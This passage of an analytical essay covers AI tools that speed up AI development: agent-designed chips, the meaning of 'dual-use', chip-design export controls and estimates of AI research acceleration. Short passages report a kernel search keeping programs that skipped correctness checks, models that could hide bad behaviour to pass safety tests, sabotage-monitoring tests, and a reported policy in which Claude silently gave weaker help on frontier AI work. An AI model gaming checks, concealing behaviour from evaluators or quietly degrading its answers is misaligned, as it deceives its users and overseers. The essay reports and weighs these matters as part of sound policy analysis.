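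Nobody manufactured this processor. Krishna and colleagues call the layout ready for tape-out, but it uses ASAP7, a 7-nanometre design kit for research and teaching that doesn't match any factory's process. A company would have to redo the physical design before it could order a chip. Critics suggested that the language models might have seen open RISC-V designs during training, a possibility that Krishna and colleagues mention and dismiss.

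That objection is weaker against the second version, which used models released in April 2026. Verkor asked it to design a circuit for TurboQuant, a method Google had announced that March for compressing the data a language model keeps in memory while generating text. Krishna and colleagues knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant. In about 80 hours, the agent chose an architecture, designed 5,129 arithmetic units and laid them out for a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, with a target clock rate of 125 MHz.

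The agent tested this circuit in simulation too. It used data from a small language model, with a context of only 64 tokens because the company had too few simulation servers for a longer one. The circuit's area of 5.7 square millimetres on a 16-nanometre process is an estimate. Even so, designing a new accelerator circuit from a research paper in 80 hours is a large advance on copying a textbook processor. Krishna and colleagues report that human review has become the main bottleneck.

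Nvidia tested its agent, HORIZON, on three older hardware design benchmarks and nine categories of a newer one (Yu, Deng et al., *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, 2026). Each problem had its own code repository, where the agent edited the design, ran the tests, and saved a new version only if it passed. HORIZON had solved 47.8% of the problems after one round and eventually solved them all, if one task with a faulty specification counts as solved. The slowest category took 82 rounds.

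HORIZON's score is less impressive than it looks because the agent could keep revising its design until it passed the same tests used to grade it. A pass shows only that the design satisfies those tests, and the earlier trouble with KernelBench shows how much tests can miss. HORIZON produced RTL and test code, not a manufactured chip, and Yu and colleagues say that designing hardware with agents remains an unsolved problem.

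Agents may do better if they write less of the RTL themselves. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, Ding, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared two approaches on 11 tasks. An agent either wrote RTL directly or wrote C++, used existing software to convert it into RTL, and then refined the result. The circuits from the second approach ran 2.6 times as fast on average, which doesn't mean that the agents finished their work any sooner.

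One task was to discard overlapping boxes in a computer vision system. By adding two short instructions to the C++ version, the agent produced a circuit that handled 256 boxes at once. When the same agent wrote RTL directly, its circuit handled 32 in one part and eight in another. The C++ circuit took about 127,000 clock cycles, compared with 1.86 million for the RTL one, but used over 20 times as much of the FPGA's basic logic. On two small tasks, however, one model did better by writing RTL directly.

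Ding and colleagues again manufactured no chips. They calculated speed from simulated clock ticks and the clock rate of an FPGA layout, and ran each experiment only once, so the average could change if the experiments were repeated. On six tasks, the weaker of the two language models reached only 40% of the stronger one's speed-up when writing RTL, but 95% when it could use the conversion software. This suggests that ordinary design software still contributes a good deal to what agents achieve.

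Other groups have tested agents' work more strictly. In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, had agents add features to an advanced RISC-V processor, which then correctly ran more than 25 trillion instructions of a standard benchmark. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes agents whose processor ran on a physical FPGA board four times during development. People set the goals for that project, suggested the main directions and decided when to stop.

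Most of these tests involve small processors, benchmark exercises or single circuits. Evidence from complete, working AI accelerators is scarce and comes mainly from Google's descriptions of its own TPUs. Shen and colleagues are similarly cautious about AI infrastructure in general. They regard the published results as a research agenda, not as evidence that language models can replace specialists.

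### What remains if design takes half as long

Krishna and colleagues predict that teams with such agents will finish the most complex designs in 3 to 6 months. If they are right, or if design time only halves, how much sooner would the chips arrive?

Goldie and colleagues date the tape-out of Trillium, Google's sixth-generation TPU, to October 2022. Google made it generally available to cloud customers 26 months later, in December 2024. Google hasn't published when the design began, so the example uses an assumed design time of 24 months, which is within the usual range.

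| Design time | Design starts | Tape-out | General availability | Total time | Share of original time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | October 2020 | October 2022 | December 2024 | 50 months | 100% |
| 12 months | October 2020 | October 2021 | December 2023 | 38 months | 76% |
| 6 months | October 2020 | April 2021 | June 2023 | 32 months | 64% |

Halving the design time removes a year, but about three-quarters of the wait remains. Even instant design would leave 26 of the 50 months.

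The delay before first use was probably shorter than 26 months, since Google could have installed the chips for its own work before offering them to customers. If installation came 12 months after tape-out, halving design time would cut the total from 36 months to 24. A company can also develop several generations at once, so faster design might let it release new chips more often even though each one still takes years.

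An FPGA can be programmed with a new design without manufacturing a new chip, but the design runs more slowly than it would on a custom chip. When Design Conductor laid out an encryption circuit for both, the circuit reached about 1 GHz on the FPGA and 3.2 GHz in the custom 7-nanometre layout. Developers are likely to keep ordering custom accelerators for large data centres, where efficiency matters a great deal.

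Those orders may have to wait for packaging. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) stated in June that the advanced packaging lines of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, had sold out through 2027. Google had reportedly turned to Intel to package TPUs in 2028. Chips designed six months early won't ship any sooner if the packaging plant has no room for them until the original date.

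## What makes such a tool dual-use

People who call AlphaEvolve or a chip design agent "dual-use" usually mean that it helps produce later AI systems, some of which could do damage. A faster kernel or a smaller arithmetic circuit does no damage by itself. The term has a stricter meaning in existing rules, and the difference affects what a government could usefully do about such tools.

### Older meanings of the term

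In export control, a dual-use item is a commercial product that also has military uses. More than 40 governments keep a shared list of such items under an agreement called the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the list includes some chip design software. The United States adopted that entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, pointed out that defence companies design chips with the same kind of software as everyone else. Export officials have to worry about who is buying a product even if they see nothing wrong with the product itself.

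In the life sciences, "dual-use" describes research whose results someone could misuse. The usual example is two experiments, published in 2012, that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The results could help health authorities recognise dangerous mutations in the wild, but could also help someone make a dangerous virus. A US policy from the same year covered only research whose results people could *directly* misapply to cause serious harm, so it wouldn't cover a better microscope, even one that sped up virology research worldwide.

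President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of weights that was, or could easily be modified to be, very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. The list was open-ended but did not mention speeding up AI research. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

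### Harm through acceleration

All of these definitions concern what somebody could do with the product, the finding or the model, while the worry about self-accelerating tools is about how soon things happen. If a tool cuts the time needed to develop new AI systems by a tenth, every later capability arrives sooner, whether people use it to find drugs or to break into power stations.

There is a reasonable case for calling these tools dual-use. Export law already covers tools that contribute only indirectly to weapons. In 2022, the concern about chip design software was that it helps make chips and that some of those chips go into military satellites, not that the software was dangerous in itself. An AI tool that writes training kernels is perhaps one step further removed from a model that helps an attacker than chip design software is from a military satellite. Calling such a tool dual-use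 also discourages officials from ignoring it just because its immediate output looks dull.

One objection is that the 2022 case led to a known kind of product, while a tool that speeds up AI development leads to whatever AI can do next. Cheap electricity and good mathematics teachers also speed up AI development, and if all of these count as dual-use, the term no longer distinguishes anything.

A more practical objection is that these tools can speed up AI development without being misused. An office that licenses dual-use chemicals tries to tell good buyers from bad ones. But a kernel that shortens training does so for every developer, and even a careful one who uses it exactly as intended brings later capabilities forward. Licences and customer checks can change who gets the acceleration, but they do little to reduce it.

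The term "dual-use" seems fair when the worry is that a rival government or a criminal group will obtain the tool. It is misleading when the worry is the overall pace of AI, because it suggests a remedy that doesn't fit. Some tools raise both worries. A coding agent that can repair a training program may also be able to write an attack on someone else's computer, and a rule based on its hacking ability could miss its effect on AI research.

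### Benefits of the same tools

Many of the savings from these tools reach people who don't build AI. Schrödinger, for example, got faster molecular models from the same product that Google uses to speed up Gemini's training. The tools can also make AI cheaper to run. If a chip draws constant power and a better kernel lets it answer 25% more requests per hour, each request needs 20% less energy and less of the chip's time. Total energy use falls only if demand grows by less than 25%, so the environmental benefit is less certain than the saving per request.

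AI agents can also do safety research. *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI Starts to Build Itself"), an essay that the news site 虎嗅网 republished from the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, cites Anthropic's disclosure that Claude agents had carried out about 800 hours of open-ended safety experiments. The agents could propose and test hypotheses on their own.

Chan and colleagues also see some benefits for supervision. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them around the clock in a way that staff would never accept. Automating routine coding can also give researchers more time to check results, though they might spend that time making models more capable instead.

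### Which research speeds up more

If the same tools accelerate both helpful and harmful capabilities, the order in which those capabilities arrive matters a great deal. For example, Chan and colleagues note that AI might learn to predict when and how malicious people will attack before it can give them much help with biological or nuclear weapons. Defences would then be stronger at any given level of danger, and faster progress could be good on balance. The order also matters for capabilities that help both attackers and defenders, such as finding flaws in software, because defenders need to repair their systems before the harmful uses spread.

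A simple calculation makes the argument easier to examine. Suppose a dangerous capability needs *K* years of research at today's pace, and a safeguard against it needs *R* years of research followed by *A* years of testing and adoption. AI speeds up capability research by a factor *c* and safety research by a factor *s*. The period of exposure, *W*, is then:

$$W = \left(\frac{R}{s} + A\right) - \frac{K}{c}$$

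The table uses invented values of 4 years for *K*, 3 for *R* and 2 for *A*, and assumes adoption takes as long as it does now.

| Speed-up | Capability arrives | Safeguard in use | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 years | 5.0 years | 1.0 year |
| Both kinds of research ×2 | 2.0 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Capability ×2, safety ×1.25 | 2.0 years | 4.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Capability ×1.25, safety ×2 | 3.2 years | 3.5 years | 0.3 years |

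Surprisingly, doubling the speed of both kinds of research makes the exposure in the second row longer, because testing and adoption don't speed up. If adoption also took half as long, the exposure would fall to six months. So even if safety research keeps pace with capability research, the exposure can grow if governments, hospitals and software companies still take years to respond. Chan and colleagues share this worry, and add that rapid progress could push officials into hasty rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce. They also acknowledge that it could make officials pay attention, and that better forecasting could help institutions adapt.

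Chan and colleagues think AI tools may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. Engineers can time a kernel and check its output, but no comparable test can establish whether a model would deceive its users, since a model that hides its bad behaviour well will pass the test. A search that keeps the highest-scoring models could even favour those that hide bad behaviour, much as Sakana AI's kernel search kept programs that had skipped the correctness check.

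This argument is plausible, but it applies much more to some safety research than to the rest. A company can instruct a model to sabotage experiments in a closed test environment and measure the percentage of attempts its monitors catch. Safety researchers can then try to raise that percentage, though it doesn't show whether a model would attempt sabotage unprompted. Repairing a known software flaw also has fairly clear tests. Capability research, too, has parts that can't be measured, such as deciding which experiments deserve a month of computing. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues found too little evidence to tell whether AI was raising productivity more in safety teams or in other teams.

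One question is whether the world could remain stable with strong offensive capabilities and weak defences. Some scholars argue that nuclear weapons have kept the peace because using them would be catastrophic, and others dispute this. The nuclear comparison is probably least reassuring for attacks that are hard to trace, because deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish.

### Five hard cases

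The definition of a self-accelerating tool covers any AI tool that helps build AI. This breadth is useful for describing a field but less useful as a test for officials to apply.

A *compiler* translates a program into instructions that a chip can run. A better compiler can speed up training for every developer who uses it, but a conventional compiler isn't an AI tool, so it falls outside the definition. A public kernel library, such as Nvidia's cuDNN, falls outside it for the same reason. If Nvidia added its agent's attention kernel to cuDNN, only the agent would meet the definition, even though most developers would benefit through the library.

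A general coding assistant counts as dual-use as soon as one AI developer uses it on a training program, although nearly all its users may be building websites or accounting systems. In its June 2026 system card (a technical report on a new model) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic announced limits on Claude's help with developing leading language models, including the design of AI accelerators. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The figure leaves out any AI development that the limits didn't cover, but it suggests that a rule could apply to particular requests without restricting the assistant's other uses.

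Anthropic's approach was contentious because these limits made Claude less effective without users' knowledge, whereas its limits on help with cyberattacks and biology are visible to them. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research. This seems a serious problem for a university group designing a chip, which could get poor advice and have no way of knowing why. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the limits, since its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

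AlphaEvolve easily meets the definition, but a customer could use the same product to plan delivery routes. The customer's evaluator determines whether a search has anything to do with AI. Tracking everyone with access to AlphaEvolve would therefore produce a long list of mostly irrelevant companies, so it would make more sense to ask customers what they are optimising.

An agent that runs training experiments is the clearest example of a self-accelerating tool, because its whole job is developing AI. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models. AI systems run the experiments under human direction. Such an agent is not necessarily the most powerful self-accelerating tool, and it is unclear how much it speeds up progress, because that depends on whether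 the experiments were worth running.

### Proposals for drawing the line

In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety made an early attempt to separate routine AI development from work that needs closer attention. They called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule would allow AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini, since engineers chose the targets and checked the results. But it might also allow a system whose operator approves hundreds of changes a day without understanding them.

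In its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system changes its own design, training or code in ways that make it "meaningfully more capable", and the improved version then makes further improvements. Gemini's contribution to faster Gemini training looks like a small piece of this loop, though a 1% saving in training time is hard to call a meaningful gain in capability. The institute expects recursive self-improvement to emerge from many gradual improvements, with no single breakthrough to mark its arrival. It acknowledges that people don't yet agree on which signals should prompt closer monitoring.

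In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. This framing is helpful because the same model could suggest the next line of code at one company and launch training runs on thousands of chips at another. Its weights would be identical, but its permissions, its tools and the amount of human review would differ, and those differences make the second case worrying.

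The Economic Observer's essay on 虎嗅网 has a more detailed scheme. It describes full recursive self-improvement as a cycle in which an AI system:

1. identifies its own weaknesses
2. proposes a new algorithm, design or training method
3. makes the change and produces a new version
4. independently checks whether the new version is better and whether it is safe
5. repeats the process with less human help each time

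No public example does all of this. AlphaEvolve depends on a score that people chose. Meta's HyperAgents seems much closer because it can modify the agent that modifies other agents, but it changes programs and workflows and doesn't retrain the underlying model. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug its own training and manage its own deployment, but people kept control of its goals, basic design and computing budget.

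The essay then proposes five levels, with stricter duties at each one. Level 1 is ordinary research assistance, and level 2 is automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal. At level 3, the system can form its own hypotheses and alter its structure. Level 4 covers systems that do most of the research and development, and level 5 is the full cycle. Applied to the hard cases, the levels give roughly these results:

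| Tool | Self-accelerating tool? | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional compiler | No | None |
| Public kernel library | No | None |
| General coding assistant | Yes, when it works on AI | 1 |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes, when it works on AI | 2 |
| Agent that runs training experiments | Yes | 1 or 2 if people choose the experiments, 3 if it forms hypotheses, 4 if it does most of the research |

The levels are useful because they describe what the system does in the development process. The essay criticises proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic for starting instead from how capable a model is and whether it could cause a catastrophe. A company could also work out its level without waiting for a benchmark, although the boundaries aren't always sharp. AlphaEvolve, for example, pursues a fixed goal but can invent a new algorithm to reach it, which begins to look like level 3.

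A larger weakness is that the levels measure autonomy rather than acceleration. A level 2 search that doubles a company's training speed could matter more than a level 4 agent that runs many poor experiments. A government that cares mainly about losing control of AI might accept this, since autonomy is central to that risk, but one that cares about the pace of progress would also need to know how much the tool achieves.

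### Export controls on chip design software

The main precedent for restricting tools that help build AI is US policy on chip design software. The policy's purpose was to limit military uses abroad, and its rules applied whether or not the software contained any AI.

The 2022 rule covered only software "specially designed" for chips with *gate-all-around* transistors, in which the part that switches the current completely surrounds the channel that carries it. These transistors are important for manufacturing processes of 3 nanometres and below. The software also had to either take a chip design from RTL code to a finished layout or optimise the design's power or timing. From October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send such software to certain countries.

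Even this narrow category was hard to define. Design software comes in modules, and companies don't usually build a separate product for each type of transistor. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that it could be hard to tell which software was specially designed for the new transistors, and asked the public which features to look for. An official deciding whether a general AI agent is specially designed for AI research would face the same problem, and probably a harder version of it, because the agent may have no features specific to that task.

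In May 2025 the bureau took a much broader approach and sent letters to the three leading suppliers, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), Cadence's letter required a licence for its design software whenever a party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. The stated reason was an "unacceptable risk" that the software would be used for military purposes. Such letters normally name particular customers, so applying them to a whole country was unusual.

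The measure could have been very disruptive. The three companies had more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to a Reuters figure in Schnitger Corporation's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025), and Synopsys (2025) suspended its financial forecasts the day it received its letter. But the measure did not affect copies already installed in China, except that the suppliers could no longer send updates or fixes.

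The restrictions lasted less than six weeks. On July 2, Synopsys announced that the bureau had withdrawn them, and Cadence told investors that it was restoring customers' access (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Trivium China (2025), a research firm, thought the ban had looked more like a tactic in US-China trade talks than a lasting policy, and the quick reversal supports that view. Because the ban was so short, it provides almost no evidence about whether a long one would slow Chinese chip design. The bureau withdrew the May letters but left the narrower 2022 rule in place.

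Checking customers has been hard too. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Cadence admitted to committing 56 violations between 2015 and 2020 by selling about $45 million of design products to China's National University of Defense Technology, which bought them under another name. Cadence knew or had reason to know who the real customer was.

Synopsys announced an agreement with OpenAI in September 2026 to develop GPT-Synopsys, a specialised model for automating chip design. The company is also exploring similar products with Chinese AI developers for customers in China, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), which relays a report by Nikkei Asia. Synopsys's chief product management officer, Ravi Subramanian, said that the whole design process for a chip now has to fit within a year. If the Chinese plan goes ahead, a Chinese model could do the same work inside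 the same American software even if OpenAI's model were kept out of China. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues more generally that export controls can delay China's progress but can't secure a lasting US lead.

The newest US rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It restricts exports of advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and it formally abolishes an unenforced Biden-era control on AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security also tightened the checks that factories and packaging companies must make on advanced chips from designers in certain countries, but the official summary in its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists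 no change to the rules on design software. Designers in those countries may finish an advanced chip much sooner with AI, but they still need a factory that is allowed to make it.

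## From a faster component to faster AI progress

Speeding up one part of a job shortens the whole job only to the extent that the rest was held up by that part. This limits how much a faster kernel can speed up training. The same limit applies to researchers, who can now get code written in minutes but may still wait days for an experiment to finish.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose one step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast. The speed-up of the whole job, *S*, is then:

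$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

In the denominator, 1 − *p* is the time that stays the same, and *p*/*s* is what remains of the faster step.

The kernel that AlphaEvolve made 1.23 times as fast, saving 1% of Gemini's training time, had taken up about 5% of that time. Amdahl's law shows how much further improvements to it could save:

| Speed of the new kernel | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times as fast | 0.9% |
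| Twice as fast | 2.5% |
| 10 times as fast | 4.5% |
| Takes no time at all | 5% |

(The top row falls just short of 1% because the 5% is rounded.) Even a kernel that ran 10 times as fast would save less than 5% of the training time.

The 5% limits the savings from speeding up this kernel, but Google can also use AlphaEvolve on other parts of training. If ten kernels each took 5% of training time, making each one 1.23 times as fast would cut total training time by about 9%.

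But each of these gains happens only once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at about threefold per year, and at that rate ordinary research adds 1% in a little over three days. The new kernel therefore put Google roughly three days ahead of where it would otherwise have been. To make algorithmic progress permanently 10% faster, Google would need about 11 more gains of this size every year, beyond those its researchers were already finding.

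### What researchers do with the time they save

If a researcher's job stays the same, Amdahl's law limits how much coding tools can speed it up. If the researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that part eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. But a researcher who can get code with almost no effort will probably use more of it, perhaps by testing an idea in four ways instead of one.

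Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to take this into account. The starting point was a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that code and other work combine like this:

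research output = (amount of code)^0.5 × (amount of other work)^0.5

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This equation assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa varied how well it does so, and the answer stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 because researchers shift their time between coding and other work. If extra code were a poor substitute for thinking and planning, researchers would have shifted much of their time from coding to that other work, and AI would need to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive to explain the eightfold output. If code were a good substitute, they would spend most of their time on it, so a roughly fivefold gain per hour would be enough.

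The code count is the weaker part of the argument. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI may use more lines to do the same thing. If its code is 1.83 times as long, a rough figure that Kwa takes from an earlier trial, then useful output rose only 4.4-fold and researchers work about twice as fast. People also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as an interactive map of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa's central estimate, which excludes help with tasks other than coding, is about 2.5. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

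### Faster researchers and faster progress

Kwa's 2.5 is an estimate of the *labour speed-up*, how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that with a labour speed-up of 4, a company would be equally happy keeping AI or giving it up and having its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings.

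The *acceleration factor* is the present rate of AI progress divided by its rate in an earlier reference period. The labour speed-up must usually be larger than the acceleration factor it produces, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and working faster doesn't give them more of it.

To convert one into the other, Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

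R&D speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast make research and development about 1.8 times as fast. To double its speed, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

This helps to reconcile two statements from Anthropic. In a March 2026 survey, its staff reported a median fourfold increase in their output. In April, the company said that AI was still well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. The formula explains much of the gap but not all of it, since a true labour speed-up of 4 would give an R&D speed-up of 2.1. Either the formula gives labour too much weight or the staff overestimated the increase in their output. Redwood Research thought a labour speed-up of 4 was very unlikely.

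### Cotra's estimate

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasoned in the opposite direction, asking how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. METR's assessment of Anthropic found in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra also works at METR but did not take part in that assessment.

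Cotra measures progress by effective compute, which combines physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that in the past each contributed one unit of growth per year, for a total of two. (The units are logarithmic, so the contributions add.) If the total doubles to four and physical compute still contributes one, algorithmic efficiency must contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast as before. If algorithmic efficiency had previously supplied two-thirds of the growth, it would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

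Improving algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter equally, so the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would have to work nine times as fast to find improvements three times as fast without extra chips. The range of 2 to 3 therefore corresponds to a labour speed-up of 4 to 9.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Growth in staff and compute used to make up for this, but Anthropic can't hire much faster than before, so AI has to help more and more just to sustain the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months of faster progress, the labour speed-up may need to be about 10, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people probably wouldn't achieve this, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

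Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. This table shows the labour speed-up under different assumptions, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find:

| Weight given to labour | Algorithms improve 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 15.6 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
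| 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6.2 |

Greenblatt's formula gives labour nearly the same weight, 0.55, but a doubling requires only a 3.5-fold labour speed-up. As Kwa applies the formula, the doubling is of research and development itself. Cotra adds the compute for the final training run, which researchers can't speed up by working faster, and then the allowance for harder ideas. People can therefore agree on how much AI progress has accelerated and still disagree by a factor of three about how much AI is helping researchers.

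Cotra finds some support for the estimate in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their gain from the company's internal models at around 12 times. The two numbers are surprisingly close, although both could easily be wrong.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The doubling in Cotra's calculation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

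Their main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
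| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. Overall, METR judges that the rate of progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The 95% interval describes the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Across methods, the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR suggests that the 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

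Some of the evidence comes from models the public has never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding newer internal models raised an earlier Anthropic estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single large jump and no lasting change of pace.

METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If this means a share of the increase, and the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI added about 0.7 and other changes about 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Outsiders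 can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Using an acceleration factor of 1.4 instead of 2 in Cotra's calculation would reduce the labour speed-up from between 6 and 9 to around 3. With the lower factor, algorithmic efficiency would need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as before, assuming it had supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier growth.

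### Other explanations for the faster trend

OpenAI had an acceleration very similar to Anthropic's a year earlier, when coding agents were still too weak to explain it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed this out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, after METR published its assessment. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement doubled once, so Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the effect of large-scale reasoning training arriving late.

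This is a good objection to treating the whole doubling as AI's contribution. It might also explain why the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since OpenAI's earlier acceleration would then be part of the comparison. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI accounts for most of the *current* acceleration, but the evidence for that view is largely redacted.

Progress may also have jumped once and then continued at a more modestly increased pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and found that the data fitted quite well if the trend afterwards was 1.63 times as steep as before. A one-off jump adds capability much as AlphaEvolve's kernel did, without making later progress faster. Still, dprkay thinks METR is probably right that the pace has now doubled, and suspects it was closer to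 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

Hiring may have helped too. Of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment, dprkay counted two who mentioned it, one of whom called it the biggest factor. The error bars are also wide enough that the change in slope could partly be noise.

### Open-ended work

Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR's estimate applies to such tasks, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) cautions that it is unclear how far the findings extend to more complex work. Models might start improving twice as fast at fixing known bugs while hardly getting better at deciding which research project to abandon, and the index would still rise twice as fast.

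There is some evidence that AI models perform less well in practice than their benchmark scores suggest. Researchers often describe a model by its *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the projections for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

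Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less such data, so the comparison doesn't directly contradict METR. Anthropic may be further ahead, and some tasks people give AI at work may be impossible for anyone. Low ability can also improve quickly. But the gap is large enough that it would be unwise to assume a doubling on benchmarks means a doubling everywhere.

A different problem with the index is that Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on a growing number of its benchmarks, which leaves less room to record further improvement. METR's own capability tests are running into a similar problem. In the full title of a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

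### How well people judge their own speed-up

Benchmarks miss a lot, but researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them may also be unreliable. The best-known test of such estimates is a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Across 246 tasks, they took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

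The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. The tools were much weaker than today's, many of the developers had little practice with them, and they worked on projects they already knew extremely well. The trial is still important evidence about human judgement, because the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 report, METR (2026) gave these results:

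| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
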